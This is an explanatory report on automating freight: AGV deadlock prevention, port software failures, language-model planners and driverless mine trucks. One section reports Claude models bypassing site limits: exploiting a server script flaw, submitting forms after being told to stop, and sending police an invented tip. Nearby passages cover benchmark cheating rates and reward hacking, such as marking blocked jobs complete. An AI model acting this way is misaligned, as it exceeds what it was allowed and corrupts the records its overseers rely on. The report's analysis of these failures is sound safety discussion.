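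Real vehicles don't keep exactly to a timetable, so the method leaves at least a braking distance free in front of each one, allows some leeway in arrival times, and computes new routes after a breakdown. In *Conflict-free Vehicle Routing*, Klimm, Gawrilow and colleagues instead specify which segments a vehicle must reserve together, but not when. Their schedules have to be safe for every order in which the vehicles might arrive. This makes the schedules tolerant of delays, but a vehicle will sometimes wait to avoid a deadlock that would never have happened.

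Cheng and colleagues use a quicker check. About every two seconds, their software looks at the next two zones on a vehicle's route. If the second zone is occupied, the software follows the chain of vehicles waiting for one another's zones and holds the vehicle back if the chain closes into a loop. Holding vehicles back can cause a different deadlock, in which several loops need the same empty zone, so the software needs another rule to handle it.

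Cranes can also be part of a deadlock (Lehmann, Grunow and Günther, 2007, *Deadlock handling for real-time control of AGVs at automated container terminals*). For example, a yard crane may be holding a container that needs an empty vehicle while every vehicle in front of it is loaded and waiting for the same crane. The crane and the vehicles then block each other even if the roads are clear.

*OpenRing* (2026) separates deadlock prevention from planning. It checks route changes from whatever planning software is used and keeps the vehicles able to clear the floor if that software fails. An operator could then try a learned model or a language-model agent as a dispatcher with less risk, since a bad plan might waste time but shouldn't cause a deadlock. The guarantee reduces throughput somewhat, because the system has to refuse some moves that would have been safe.

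### Why the vehicles' area is closed to people

These methods work because the controller commands everything that moves. At Altenwerder, pedestrians may not enter the AGV area. A segment reserved for a vehicle therefore stays empty until that vehicle arrives, and the software can plan the next few minutes of traffic without predicting anyone's behaviour. If outside lorries used the same roads, a driver who missed a turning could occupy a segment reserved for an AGV.

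Because the area is closed, one faulty vehicle can halt several working ones. If it breaks down in the middle of the area, staff can go in only after the operator has stopped the traffic around them.

Driverless lorries with their own cameras and lidar are meant to make the fence less necessary. But China's Ministry of Transport still defines a driverless container truck as one that works without human intervention in a limited or closed area. In *Turning Legacy into Advantage*, the consultancy Portwise reports that in simulations, as roads fill up, such vehicles lose more time than human drivers when they merge, give way or cross junctions. Its remedies include traffic lights and central route control, which bring back much of the central direction even though each vehicle can detect obstacles for itself.

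Portwise also says that terminals don't yet widely use autonomous driving in full-scale daily work. The supplier Venti says in *Port Automation Horizons* that it has handed over a fully driverless fleet to a port operator, which runs it around the clock. Both claims could be true, since one fleet doesn't amount to wide use. Portwise sells simulations and Venti sells the vehicles' driving system, so both have a commercial interest in the subject.

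### What upsets the plan

A fence keeps people out of the automated area, but late ships, wrong data, bad weather and breakdowns can still disrupt work there. If a ship is late, the containers waiting for it take up yard space for longer, and another ship may need the cranes assigned to it. If a container's recorded position is wrong, the crane goes to the wrong place, and someone has to find the container before it can be moved. Wind can stop the cranes, and Gawrilow and colleagues also lower the AGVs' maximum speed in poor weather. A broken yard crane can leave a whole block of containers out of reach.

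Transport for NSW's *Unforeseen Events Running Sheet*, an official log for terminals and hauliers in New South Wales, Australia, gives some idea of how common these problems are. Of 13 entries between 10 January and 21 April 2024, eight concern weather, three a terminal operating system, one a lorry-booking system and one a blocked road. One of the operating-system failures lasted nine hours, longer than any of the weather entries, which lasted between one and five. The log describes the systems as "compromised", which does not necessarily mean that anyone attacked them. Thirteen entries are too few to establish a pattern.

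Many smaller exceptions never reach such a log. In *Turning Legacy into Advantage*, Marcos Carneiro of the software company CONROO describes lorries that arrive early, late or with incomplete documents, and containers whose status has changed since booking. He reckons good staff can deal with 20 exceptions a day but not 400. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a terminal can seem well run until one fault affects hundreds of containers at once.

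### Felixstowe's change of software in 2018

Felixstowe, Britain's busiest container port, had such a fault after it replaced its terminal operating system on 10 June 2018. The new software, nGen, belonged to the port's owner, Hutchison Ports, which already used it at 25 other ports. A port spokesperson told the East Anglian Daily Times that the port had trained nearly 2,000 staff and run more than 165 hours of live trials.

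Lorries soon queued for up to 16 hours. In a letter dated 12 June, the port blamed "communication inconsistencies" in the container yard and expected normal service within 24 to 36 hours, according to Port Technology International's *New Port of Felixstowe System Causes Delays* (2018). An unnamed source told The Loadstar, a shipping news site, that at one stage the port struggled to unload more than eight containers an hour. It is unclear from the report whether this rate was for the whole port or for each crane.

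The trouble lasted for months. The port admitted that it had inaccurate data on where some containers were, that some had missed their trains and that poor stacking was causing unproductive moves (The Maritime Executive, *After Software Disruption, Felixstowe Works to Restore Service*). Rail volumes fell by 23% (Port Technology International, *Felixstowe Rail Volumes Down 23% After Port IT Issues*, 2018). Maersk moved two services to Liverpool for 12 weeks. In August, British freight forwarders complained that some ships were cancelling calls and others were leaving before they had loaded or unloaded all their containers (The Maritime Executive, *UK Forwarders Report Continued Disruption at Felixstowe*, 2018). The shipping line OOCL moved a service to Southampton after more than two months of delays, according to The Loadstar.

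The port opened another storage area with room for 4,000 TEU of empty containers. It also changed how the software ordered the stacks so that cranes had fewer boxes to shift. These and other adjustments brought productivity back to 80% of its earlier level.

People were driving Felixstowe's cranes and yard vehicles at the time. Their skill was of limited use when the record of container locations was wrong, because a driver can't search thousands of similar boxes by eye. A fully automated terminal would probably cope even less well with the same errors, since no driver would be there to notice that the crane had the wrong box in front of it.

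The Loadstar blames the problems at Felixstowe on the difficulty of replacing software in a working port, since Hutchison's earlier installations had been in new terminals. Nobody has shown that nGen itself was a bad product. Felixstowe's old system was also connected to shipping lines, forwarders and hauliers through a shared data platform dating from 1984, and the port had to move all of those connections. The Loadstar suggests constant small upgrades instead of one big switch. That would reduce the risk on any single day, but the old and new software would have to keep matching records of every container for as long as both were running.

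## Learned models and language-model agents as planners

Engineers can prove that some of the dispatching and routing methods described so far work, including the reservation rules that prevent deadlock. A learned model comes with no such proof, because its behaviour depends on the examples it learned from.

A terminal might choose yard slots with a fixed rule that puts any container with a collection appointment in the next two days near the top of a stack. An engineer can list the ways this rule could fail, such as a missing appointment or a lorry that never comes. A learned model would instead estimate when each container will leave, based on when thousands of earlier containers with similar owners, weights and contents left. The model may well be right more often, since it can use patterns that people haven't noticed, but nobody can say beforehand which containers it will get wrong.

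A learned model can also fail when conditions change. Suppose containers bound for the railway usually leave within three days, and then a landslide closes the line for two weeks. Unless someone corrects the model, it keeps predicting three days, and the yard crane keeps stacking rail containers on top of containers that lorries are coming to collect. A fixed rule can also go out of date, but a planner who reads it can see that it assumes a working railway.

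### Stacking 63 containers

Cooper (2024), in *Applying Predictive Machine Learning to Expand Flow in Container Yard Operations*, looks for ways to speed up American terminals, where the dockworkers' contract rules out full automation. Despite the title, most of the method is optimisation. The part that comes from data is a set of three formulas that Cooper takes from earlier work by Ting and colleagues, who used discriminant analysis, a statistical method that fits weights to cases already sorted into groups. Leaving out a small term for the firm receiving the goods, they are:

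- *C₁* = −0.985 + 1.281*c*
- *C₂* = −13.239 + 4.698*c*
- *C₃* = −37.387 + 7.688*c*

Here *c* is a value for the cargo, and the container belongs to the category with the highest score. The first category scores highest up to about *c* = 3.6, the second up to about 8.1 and the third beyond that, and no engineer chose these boundaries.

Weights like these are valid only if the inputs have the same definitions and units as when the formulas were fitted. Cooper calculates *c* by multiplying the container's weight, the likelihood of collection within a given period, and the days left before storage charges begin, but gives no unit for the weight. If the unit is tonnes, a 20-tonne container with a 50% likelihood of collection and four days left has a *c* of 40, and most loaded containers would fall into the third category.

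Cooper tested the system on a laptop-class computer with 63 sample containers in a hypothetical yard, using processing times from interviews with terminal operators. With containers placed at random, the baseline yard handled 37 a day and had a relative processing time of 370. Dividing the yard into sections, by whether containers had appointments and whether their free storage had run out, cut the time to 330. Adding the scored stacking raised the number handled to 49 a day. These results amount to 11% less time and 32% more containers, although Cooper reports both gains as 10–20%. The complete system also moves lorry appointments from busy hours to quiet ones.

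Random placement is a weak baseline because planners at real terminals already follow some rules. Cooper leaves training a neural network on live yard data to future work, so the study is better evidence for sorting containers than for learned prediction.

### A language model that writes the dispatcher

Dispatching software written for one terminal rarely suits the roads and rules of another. *PortAgent* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write a version for each new terminal. The model looks up an example program, describes the new terminal's problem mathematically, turns the description into code and runs it. If the code fails, the model reads the error message and tries again, up to three rounds. A conventional optimisation solver, rather than the model, then finds the vehicles' routes.

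Hu and colleagues tested this in a desktop simulation with 30 AGVs and a road network of 20 nodes, not in a live terminal. Each test added one of three constraints: a closed road, a bridge too low for one vehicle, or a compulsory route for dangerous goods. They generated five versions of each constraint and worded every version in three ways, as a technician, an engineer or a mathematician might, which made 45 tests. PortAgent passed if its total travel distance matched that of a program a human expert had written for the same case.

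All 45 programs ran, and 42 gave the right total. The average time was 83 seconds, compared with the several hours to several days that Hu and colleagues estimate for specialists. The other three programs misrepresented the request. For example, one request required a container of dangerous goods to pass through a particular stretch of road, but the program confined the whole journey to that stretch. Automatic retries can't catch such mistakes because the code runs without producing an error message. At this failure rate, a terminal that changed its rules ten times a day would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one wrong program each day (1 − (42/45)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50).

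The test was also easier than real dispatching. Each AGV already had its job, and the basic model let two vehicles use the same segment at once, so the software did not have to assign jobs or deal with deadlocks. The scoring could also pass a program that ignored the low bridge. If the over-height vehicle's shortest route avoided the bridge anyway, the total distance would be the same.

Hu and colleagues conclude that PortAgent removes the need for specialists, because they found no statistically significant difference between requests worded by a technician, an engineer and a mathematician. But the technician's wording succeeded in 13 of 15 tests, the engineer's in 14 and the mathematician's in all 15, and groups of 15 are too small to rule out a real difference. Specialists also wrote the example programs, and when Hu and colleagues removed the library of examples and modelling rules, the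 success rate fell to 26.7%. Removing retries instead lowered it to 33.3%. Newer language models would probably misread fewer requests, but a terminal would still need a way to find the ones they misread.

### Qingdao's berth planner

The port of Qingdao uses a planning agent daily to schedule ships carrying bulk cargo such as iron ore. The Berth Planning Agent went into operation in November 2025, according to *Qingdao Port pushes intelligence deployment* (Zhao, 2026). Zhao Weili, who directs a control centre at the port, says in the same report that planners used to combine 132 ship-related variables by hand, revising the plan several times a day. Accounts of the system mention this figure, but the software doesn't necessarily use the same number of variables.

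The accounts differ on what happens to a finished plan. According to Zhao's report, in the journalist's own words, the agent sends instructions directly to port equipment and terminal systems. In the Qingdao Morning Post, 郭, 吴 and colleagues (2025) describe a longer chain, in which the plan passes to the terminal operating system and a coordination system, work orders and commands go out automatically, and machines move into position, check themselves and start. In Dry Cargo International's *Qingdao uses AI to berth bulk carriers*, the information goes to the *operators* of the equipment, who could presumably question it. The Morning Post's version best fits how terminals usually work. Neither it nor Zhao's report mentions a planner approving the plan first.

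People may still do the unloading even if the machines start automatically. In the month the agent went live, *Qingdao Port Almost Runs Itself* (Sun and Song, 2025) described an operator at the port using a joystick to control two cranes scooping ore from a ship.

Zhao Weili puts the agent's berthing accuracy at around 80%. 郭 and colleagues give the same figure without attribution, and neither account defines it. It could mean that planners would accept the agent's choice of berth for four ships in five. Someone would then have to correct the fifth, and a port that sent every plan straight to its machines would regularly send bad ones. The figure could also mean that four ships in five berth at the planned time, in which case some of the errors may be due to ships arriving late.

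It is also unclear what kind of software this is. 郭 and colleagues write that the port builds its agents on a large model, but that model could be directing an ordinary optimiser, as in PortAgent. Zhao reports that the system refines its decisions with each new ship. If so, the port would have to keep testing it, because a good result in November might not apply to the system running in January.

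### Agents that order from one another

Researchers have tested language-model agents more thoroughly in the beer game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a supply chain as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week each orders stock from the next one up, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Players pay for the stock they hold and for the orders they can't fill. A small rise in sales tends to cause large swings in orders further up the chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. It happens partly because players who are low on stock order more without allowing for what is already on its way.

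In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave each role to a separate agent and ran every model 30 times over 25 simulated weeks. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who played under the same conditions.

| Model | Average cost | Cost of worst run | Standard deviation as share of average |
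|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without any special help, GPT-5 mini's games cost 33% less on average than the student teams' games, and Qwen-3 4B's cost 77% less. Those percentages imply that the average student game cost between 5,900 and 6,900, so GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than an average student game. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, had reported that systems using the newest models overcame the bullwhip effect. The later results qualify this finding, because agents that did well on average could still order very differently from one run to the next.

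Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences "agent bullwhip". They measure it by comparing how much two neighbouring players' orders vary between runs in the same week:

Ψₖ = Var(*qₖ*) / Var(*qₖ₋₁*)

Here *qₖ* is the order that player *k* places, and player *k* − 1 is the one nearer the customer. If Ψ is 3 at each step from retailer to factory, the factory's variance is 27 times the retailer's. The differences also grew from week to week. They appeared even when customers bought four units every week, so changes in demand couldn't have caused them.

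Taking the most common of many answers should reduce instability caused by random variation in a model's answers. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per decision, and orders remained about as unstable. They conclude that the models lacked a sound ordering policy. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 had a more basic problem, breaking the ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

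Capping each agent's spending at a fixed budget worked better, cutting costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Telling every agent what customers were buying that week also helped, but the more advanced models did worse when they also received five weeks of history and an analysis. The largest improvement came from training Qwen-3 4B on simulated games, with one shared model learning from all four positions. Training a separate model for each position on that position's own costs made orders only slightly steadier, and extreme orders persisted.

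That last result matters most for freight because, like players in the beer game, a terminal, a railway and a haulier book capacity from one another with delays, and each pays its own costs. They are separate firms that may be unwilling to share the data needed to train one model together. The game's cost figures don't transfer to a port, though, because the game has no berths, cranes or weather, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

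### Rewarding the wrong thing

A single planner can cause similar trouble if its goal leaves something out. Suppose a terminal scores its planning software on crane moves per hour. The crane takes 2 minutes to move an ordinary container and 8 to move an awkward one, such as one whose load sticks out of its frame. Ten awkward containers arrive in each eight-hour shift, and more ordinary ones than the crane can handle.

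If the crane takes the ten awkward containers as they come, they use 80 of its 480 minutes, leaving time for 200 ordinary ones. That makes 210 moves, or 26.25 an hour. If the software postpones all ten, the crane makes 240 moves, or 30 an hour. The score rises by 14%, but after a week a terminal working three shifts a day has 210 awkward containers waiting, any of which might hold a part that a factory or a power station needs.

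An optimiser would find this policy as readily as a learned model would. The terminal could instead give credit for the expected minutes of work, so that an awkward container earns four times as much as an ordinary one, and subtract a little for each day of delay. This works only if the expected times are right. If an awkward container earns 10 minutes' credit but takes 8, the software can score higher by leaving ordinary ones waiting. A firm 24-hour deadline would prevent the backlog, though the software could still hold every awkward container until the twenty-third hour. It would therefore help to monitor a figure that doesn't count towards the software's score, such as the longest time any container has been waiting.

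Language-model developers have the same problem in training. Gray Swan, an AI security company, explains in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that when training rewards a model for passing a check, the model may find a way to pass without doing the work. An agent with this habit might mark a blocked job as complete, which would be worse than postponing it because the terminal's records would be wrong.

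### Do general-purpose agents stay within limits?

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Most of the cases involved a model working around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as instructed, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. One model met an error in a university's online analysis tool and used a flaw in a script on the server to run the calculations anyway. Another, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times, expecting another confirmation page. In a separate task, it sent a police department an invented tip about a homicide. Its instructions for that task prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting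 forms.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. None of the cases involved a port or a fleet, and a failure rate can't be calculated from a list of incidents. The repeated form submissions are the closest to logistics, because hauliers and forwarders book lorry slots and file cargo documents through web forms. An agent that expected one more confirmation page could book or cancel a real slot. The university case suggests that an agent that gets an error from a terminal's software could find another way in, which is less likely but more serious. Neither case is evidence about software that steers cranes or AGVs.

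In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated at a rate of 4.1%, according to TechRadar. Models from several other companies had rates of 10% or more. Gray Swan argues that even a low rate adds up because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

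The rate of cheating depends heavily on the test. On CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating, the lowest mentioned in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, and Grok had a 78% probability. Such measurements can miss cases, so Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which uses a language model to detect cheating in its own evaluations, treats its results as lower bounds. Outside benchmarks, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception.

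These benchmarks can help a port choose between models, but they can't predict how often an agent would break a berthing rule, because their scenarios cover other work. It is safer to enforce limits outside the agent. If an agent's account lacks permission to submit a booking, the agent can't submit one even if it misreads the last page. Anthropic likewise says that alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend) may not be enough without restricted access and continuous monitoring, according to ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

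### Safety knowledge that nobody has written down

Limits of this kind work only for dangers that someone has thought to specify. Shinkyu Park, the engineer who gave the earlier example of a ship with hazardous cargo, objects that AI is poor at understanding the unwritten safety criteria that experienced staff use. An optimiser without a rule against it will put two such ships side by side if that saves an hour. A learned model might learn from past plans to keep them apart, but if planners always did so, the data contains no accident that shows the reason.

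Park also suggests in Arab News that staff could explain their rules in plain language and a language model could translate them into operational rules. The critical ones would become fixed constraints, and people would make the final decision. For two ships *i* and *j* that must not be neighbours, the constraint might be |*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*| ≥ *d* whenever both are at the quay, where *p* is a ship's position and *d* is the safe distance. A separate program could reject any plan that breaks this constraint, whatever software drew up the plan. China's transport ministry expects ports to do something similar for stored cargo. In its guide, the ministry rates coded separation rules for dangerous goods, with automatic alerts, as ready for demonstration projects.

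PortAgent tested the proposal's translation step, and its mistake over the dangerous-goods route shows how that step can fail. A planner who reads "keep these ships apart" on a screen may not notice that the code checks only adjacent berths. It would be safer to show the planner example plans, some allowed and some forbidden, and ask whether the software has sorted them correctly. The same examples could also test the software whenever it changes.

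Constraints can therefore capture most of the knowledge that staff can state. It is harder to capture problems they recognise only when they see them, such as a new combination of wind, tide and cargo. An approval step can catch these if a human planner examines the plan, and each rejection can then become a new rule. Before its experienced planners retire, a port could give them a batch of plans that satisfy every coded rule and count how many they reject as unsafe, to estimate how much knowledge the rules still lack.

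## Driverless trucks in mines and on public roads

A driverless truck adjusts its steering and brakes many times a second, so nobody can approve each adjustment. People can only set its operating limits in advance, by deciding where and in what conditions it may drive. Engineers call these limits the truck's "operational design domain". Any claim that a truck drives safely applies only to certain roads in certain conditions.

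A mine operator controls the mine's roads and who may enter, so it can adapt the surroundings to the trucks, for example by fitting its other vehicles with equipment that reports their positions. A freight company can't do this on a public highway, so it has to choose routes and conditions that its trucks can already handle, and the trucks have to detect other road users with their own sensors.

Operating limits only help if someone notices when conditions have exceeded them. In March 2019, two driverless trucks collided in heavy rain at Jimblebar, BHP's iron ore mine in Western Australia. One was carrying ore at 27 km/h and the other was empty and moving at 14 km/h, according to Mining Technology. No workers were nearby and nobody was hurt. The state's director of mine safety said that BHP had not limited the trucks' speed when the unexpected rain came. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle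 detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) explains that the trucks could not detect a wet road ahead, so they relied on traction control and on staff to set a lower speed for the area. The state's code of practice mentioned suspending work in "adverse weather" but gave no specific guidance on heavy rain.

### How a mine directs its trucks

Driverless haulage starts with a digital map. Staff survey the pit and draw in the lanes, intersections, and loading and dumping areas. The converted trucks at Roy Hill, another iron ore mine in Western Australia, navigate by such a map, according to ProcessOnline's *Autonomous mine meets safety metrics* (2023). The map soon goes out of date because digging and dumping keep changing the ground. Pascoe and colleagues describe trucks that reversed over earth banks nobody had surveyed. The trucks' sensors detected the banks at first, but the way could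 appear clear to staff looking at the map, and they overrode the warning.

Central software gives each truck a job and a route. It also reserves the next stretch of road for that truck alone, much as a terminal's control system does for AGVs.

A container terminal can close its AGV area to people, but a mine needs water carts, graders, bulldozers and light vehicles to work among the trucks. Each of these manned vehicles reports its position over a wireless network and carries a screen that shows the trucks' permitted paths. The system also draws a protective "bubble" around each one, and a truck slows or stops if its path runs into a bubble. A vehicle without this equipment may enter only with an escort that has it.

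The trucks also scan for obstacles with lidar and radar. At the time of Pascoe and colleagues' study, the sensors could not distinguish tumbleweed from a road divider or an unequipped vehicle, and sudden detections made some trucks brake and slide out of their lanes. Detection is also weaker behind the truck. In *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, a 2023 review funded by the US government's institute for workplace safety research, Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that trucks have reversed into obstacles their sensors missed.

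A truck that loses contact with the network stops, because it can no longer receive warnings that a manned vehicle has entered its path. This fallback state isn't always safe. At Jimblebar, sudden stops after network failures frequently took trucks out of their lanes. In a separate incident in July 2017, an empty truck going down a wet ramp at 47 km/h lost traction, braked, left its programmed path, braked harder and slid into an earth bank. Engineers found that it had operated as designed, but Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* that emergency braking may not be the best response to a slide.

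### An intersection that existed only in the software

The digital map can also wrongly include a road that nobody could recognise on the ground. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a case of this on a night shift at Jimblebar in August 2014.

A control-room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to position it under an excavator's bucket. The mine had released the intersection and the loop for use in the control system, but nobody had put up signs, marked the intersection on the ground or told other drivers what it was for.

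A manned water cart was coming the other way. Its driver didn't know the truck was about to turn across the road, and tried to swerve clear when they realised. The truck detected the water cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The collision badly damaged the truck, and the driver of the water cart suffered minor injuries.

WorkSafe WA, the state's safety regulator, lists inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system as a contributory cause. The water cart had a screen that could show the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. A human truck driver might have signalled the turn or waited for the water cart to pass. The driverless truck was following a valid instruction to turn, based on a road layout that only the software and the control room had.

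As a simple precaution, mines could keep a new road locked in the software until someone at the site confirms that the signs are up. The mining industry also changed the trucks. According to Pascoe and colleagues, trucks in Western Australia got a function that predicts where manned vehicles are heading, so that they can slow down earlier, only after this collision.

The screens remain a weak safeguard because drivers have to look away from the road to use them. In one near miss that Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe, the driver of a light vehicle couldn't find a truck's path on the screen and zoomed out to look for it. By then both vehicles were entering an intersection, and they stopped five to ten metres apart.

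### Two halted trucks that drove off

A stopped truck can be dangerous too. In December 2019, two driverless trucks at another open pit began to move as two operators were about to climb aboard. The state's Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety (DMIRS) reconstructed the events in its *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021).

A trailer providing wireless coverage failed, and some vehicles in the area lost contact with the network. The two trucks stopped. Staff assumed that the trucks had also lost contact and could not restart on their own, so they sent two operators to drive them away manually. Other staff were told to deactivate the vehicles in the area.

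In fact the trucks were still in contact. They had stopped because vehicles near them had lost contact, and the system was projecting a protective bubble that held the trucks in place. While the operators were walking up to the trucks, someone deactivated the last of those vehicles. Its bubble disappeared, so the trucks resumed their last command. They sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into a cab and took control, and the other stepped aside as the second truck drove past.

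The trucks had been in "exception mode", not "suspended". In exception mode, a truck waits for a problem to clear and then carries on, so it is unsafe to approach. Lights on each truck showed its mode, but neither operator checked them. DMIRS suggests that earlier communication faults may have made the operators less wary. It also lists weaknesses in the system: the network had little backup, the trucks did not detect a person about to board, and staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls.

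DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also told them to improve training, assess the risk of letting staff override safety controls, and consider moving stranded trucks by remote control. A stricter rule would stop any truck from restarting after a fault until someone had confirmed that nobody was near it. This would add delay each time the network failed, which may be why a mine would prefer trucks that restart by themselves.

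Several other incidents happened during restarts. In October 2018, a worker restarted a stopped truck by hand and drove it into the path of a driverless one, because the restarted truck had not yet resumed broadcasting its position. In February 2019, a truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine stopped when its connection dropped, then reversed into a parked truck after the connection returned. The company's chief executive said this was not a failure of the autonomous system, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick think there was clearly some kind of communications error. Australia's Mining Monthly reports that an autonomous vehicle similarly reversed into an excavator, with a mineworker in the area, after a communications failure and a system reset. The general argument for delegation depends on a system in trouble being able to enter a fallback state that does little harm, and these cases suggest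 that it must also be able to leave that state safely.

### Are driverless trucks safer?

In mines they probably are, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. Pascoe and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They classified 998 truck incidents recorded at one mine, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify as Jimblebar, in the financial years 2014 to 2018, while BHP was replacing drivers with automation. The main differences were:

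| Type of incident | Trucks with drivers (566 incidents) | Driverless trucks (432 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to a person | 136 | 3 |
| Contact between a truck and another machine | 135 | 32 |
| Failure to give way to another truck | 74 | 0 |
| Truck slid or left its lane | 20 | 190 |
| System detected a possible collision | No such category | 135 |

Driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours, about 11% fewer than the 968 for trucks with drivers. This comparison may understate the benefit of automation. Three-quarters of the driverless incidents are in the last two rows of the table. A driverless system records these events automatically, whereas a driver who drifts slightly out of lane or brakes early for a grader is unlikely to report it.

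The fall in injuries is more convincing. The incident rates imply about 585,000 hours of driving with drivers and 499,000 without, so the injury rate fell from roughly 230 to 6 per million hours. Many of the earlier injuries were to drivers' backs, necks and shoulders, from sitting for long periods in trucks jolted by rough roads and falling rock. Taking the driver out of the truck prevents those injuries, however well the truck drives itself.

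The same study also reports a 91% fall in the mine's overall incident rate, from 589 per million hours in the 2014 financial year to 51 in 2018, but this is weaker evidence. The rate first rose to 858 and was still 540 in 2017, so nearly all of the fall came in the final year. Replacing drivers can't explain a drop of that size if driverless trucks had only 11% fewer incidents per hour. Pascoe and colleagues also give an average rate of 921 for the whole period, which is impossible because it is higher than the rate in any single year. There must be an error in either the hours or the incident counts.

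In 2022 Brandon Craig, who ran BHP's iron ore business in Western Australia, told investors that autonomous trucks at Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than the company's non-autonomous mines. It's unclear whether he was comparing them per hour, per truck or per tonne, and the mines may also differ in their roads, traffic and reporting habits. According to AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*, BHP planned to automate about 85% of its ore haulage in the region.

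Rio Tinto reports an even larger difference, with 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at autonomous sites and 2.76 at manual ones. Most of its autonomous sites are in Australia, so the figures partly compare Australian mines with mines elsewhere. Haight and Burgess-Limerick still conclude that collision risk appears to be about ten times lower with driverless trucks. That may well be right for the best-run mines, but the estimate relies heavily on figures from the companies that bought the trucks.

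Manufacturers are a poorer source on injuries. Epiroc's announcement about Roy Hill, reported by The Construction Index, covers 78 converted trucks that have moved more than 500 million tonnes and driven 12.1 million kilometres, but it includes no injury or collision rate. Even a claim of no injuries would need careful reading, because driverless trucks have no drivers to injure, and the important figure would be injuries to everyone else at the mine.

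Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents with driverless haul trucks among summaries that Western Australia's regulator published for January 2010 to May 2021. Eighteen were encounters with manned vehicles, including seven collisions, and ten were losses of traction on wet roads. The summaries don't include hours driven, so they can't be used to calculate incident rates. Australia was the only country where Haight and Burgess-Limerick could get detailed incident reports of this kind. A search of 91,957 American mining incidents from 2010 to 2020 found none involving automated mining equipment. The detailed evidence comes from a shrinking share of the world's driverless haul trucks, since Australia had about two-thirds of them in 2022, according to figures that Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite, but just over a quarter by July 2025, according to Singh's figures.

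Even with a complete record, incident counts depend on how staff classify events. When Pascoe and colleagues first searched the mine's database for health and safety incidents, they missed cases they knew about. Staff had filed a significant number of driverless incidents under "financial" impact, presumably because they saw damage to a truck with nobody in it as only a repair cost. A company that counted only incidents in its safety category would make driverless trucks look safer than they were.

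### New hazards in place of old ones

Automation also changed the causes of incidents at Jimblebar. With drivers, the most common hazard was a driver's lack of awareness, which was a factor in 25% of incidents. With driverless trucks, it was the condition of the road, at 27%. Roads also got wet before automation, but drivers could see the rain, slow down and warn one another by radio. Without drivers, someone else had to notice the water and enter a speed limit.

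Some hazards were new. Loss of communications caused 38 of the driverless incidents. Others happened because piles of earth were missing from the map or nobody had switched on a virtual barrier. Drivers of light vehicles who wanted to inspect an area had to lock it electronically to keep trucks out, but some forgot or did not press the button properly, and trucks drove in. People still made mistakes, but now while mapping, locking or overriding. *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023) explores this change in miners' work through interviews with 25 employees.

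People can also become too confident in the trucks. In January 2018, a light vehicle failed to give way at an intersection and passed within ten metres of a turning truck, which had already braked. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver was relying on the truck to stop. The road was dry and the truck did stop, but if the driver did the same thing on a wet road, the truck might slide, and the result could be fatal.

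### Freight on public roads

On a public highway, cars don't report their positions and no central system reserves the road, so a driverless truck has to work out for itself what is around it and what to do next. Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company that began driverless freight runs in Texas in spring 2025, uses cameras, other sensors and onboard computers for this. Its software identifies vehicles and hazards, anticipates dangers so the truck doesn't depend on sudden braking, and controls the truck. Recognising road users generally requires learned models. Financial Express, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes one truck letting cars merge and another changing lanes to give a stopped truck more room. The trucks can't sound their horns on their own.

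Aurora has gradually expanded where and when its driverless trucks can operate. Jacobs (2026) reports in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that the first software release covered daytime driving between Dallas and Houston. Later releases added night driving and the route to El Paso, then the varied terrain and climate of the American South and Southwest. Trucks now drive the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix in about 15 hours. Under federal limits on working hours, a lone human driver would need at least 25 hours, including a 10-hour rest.

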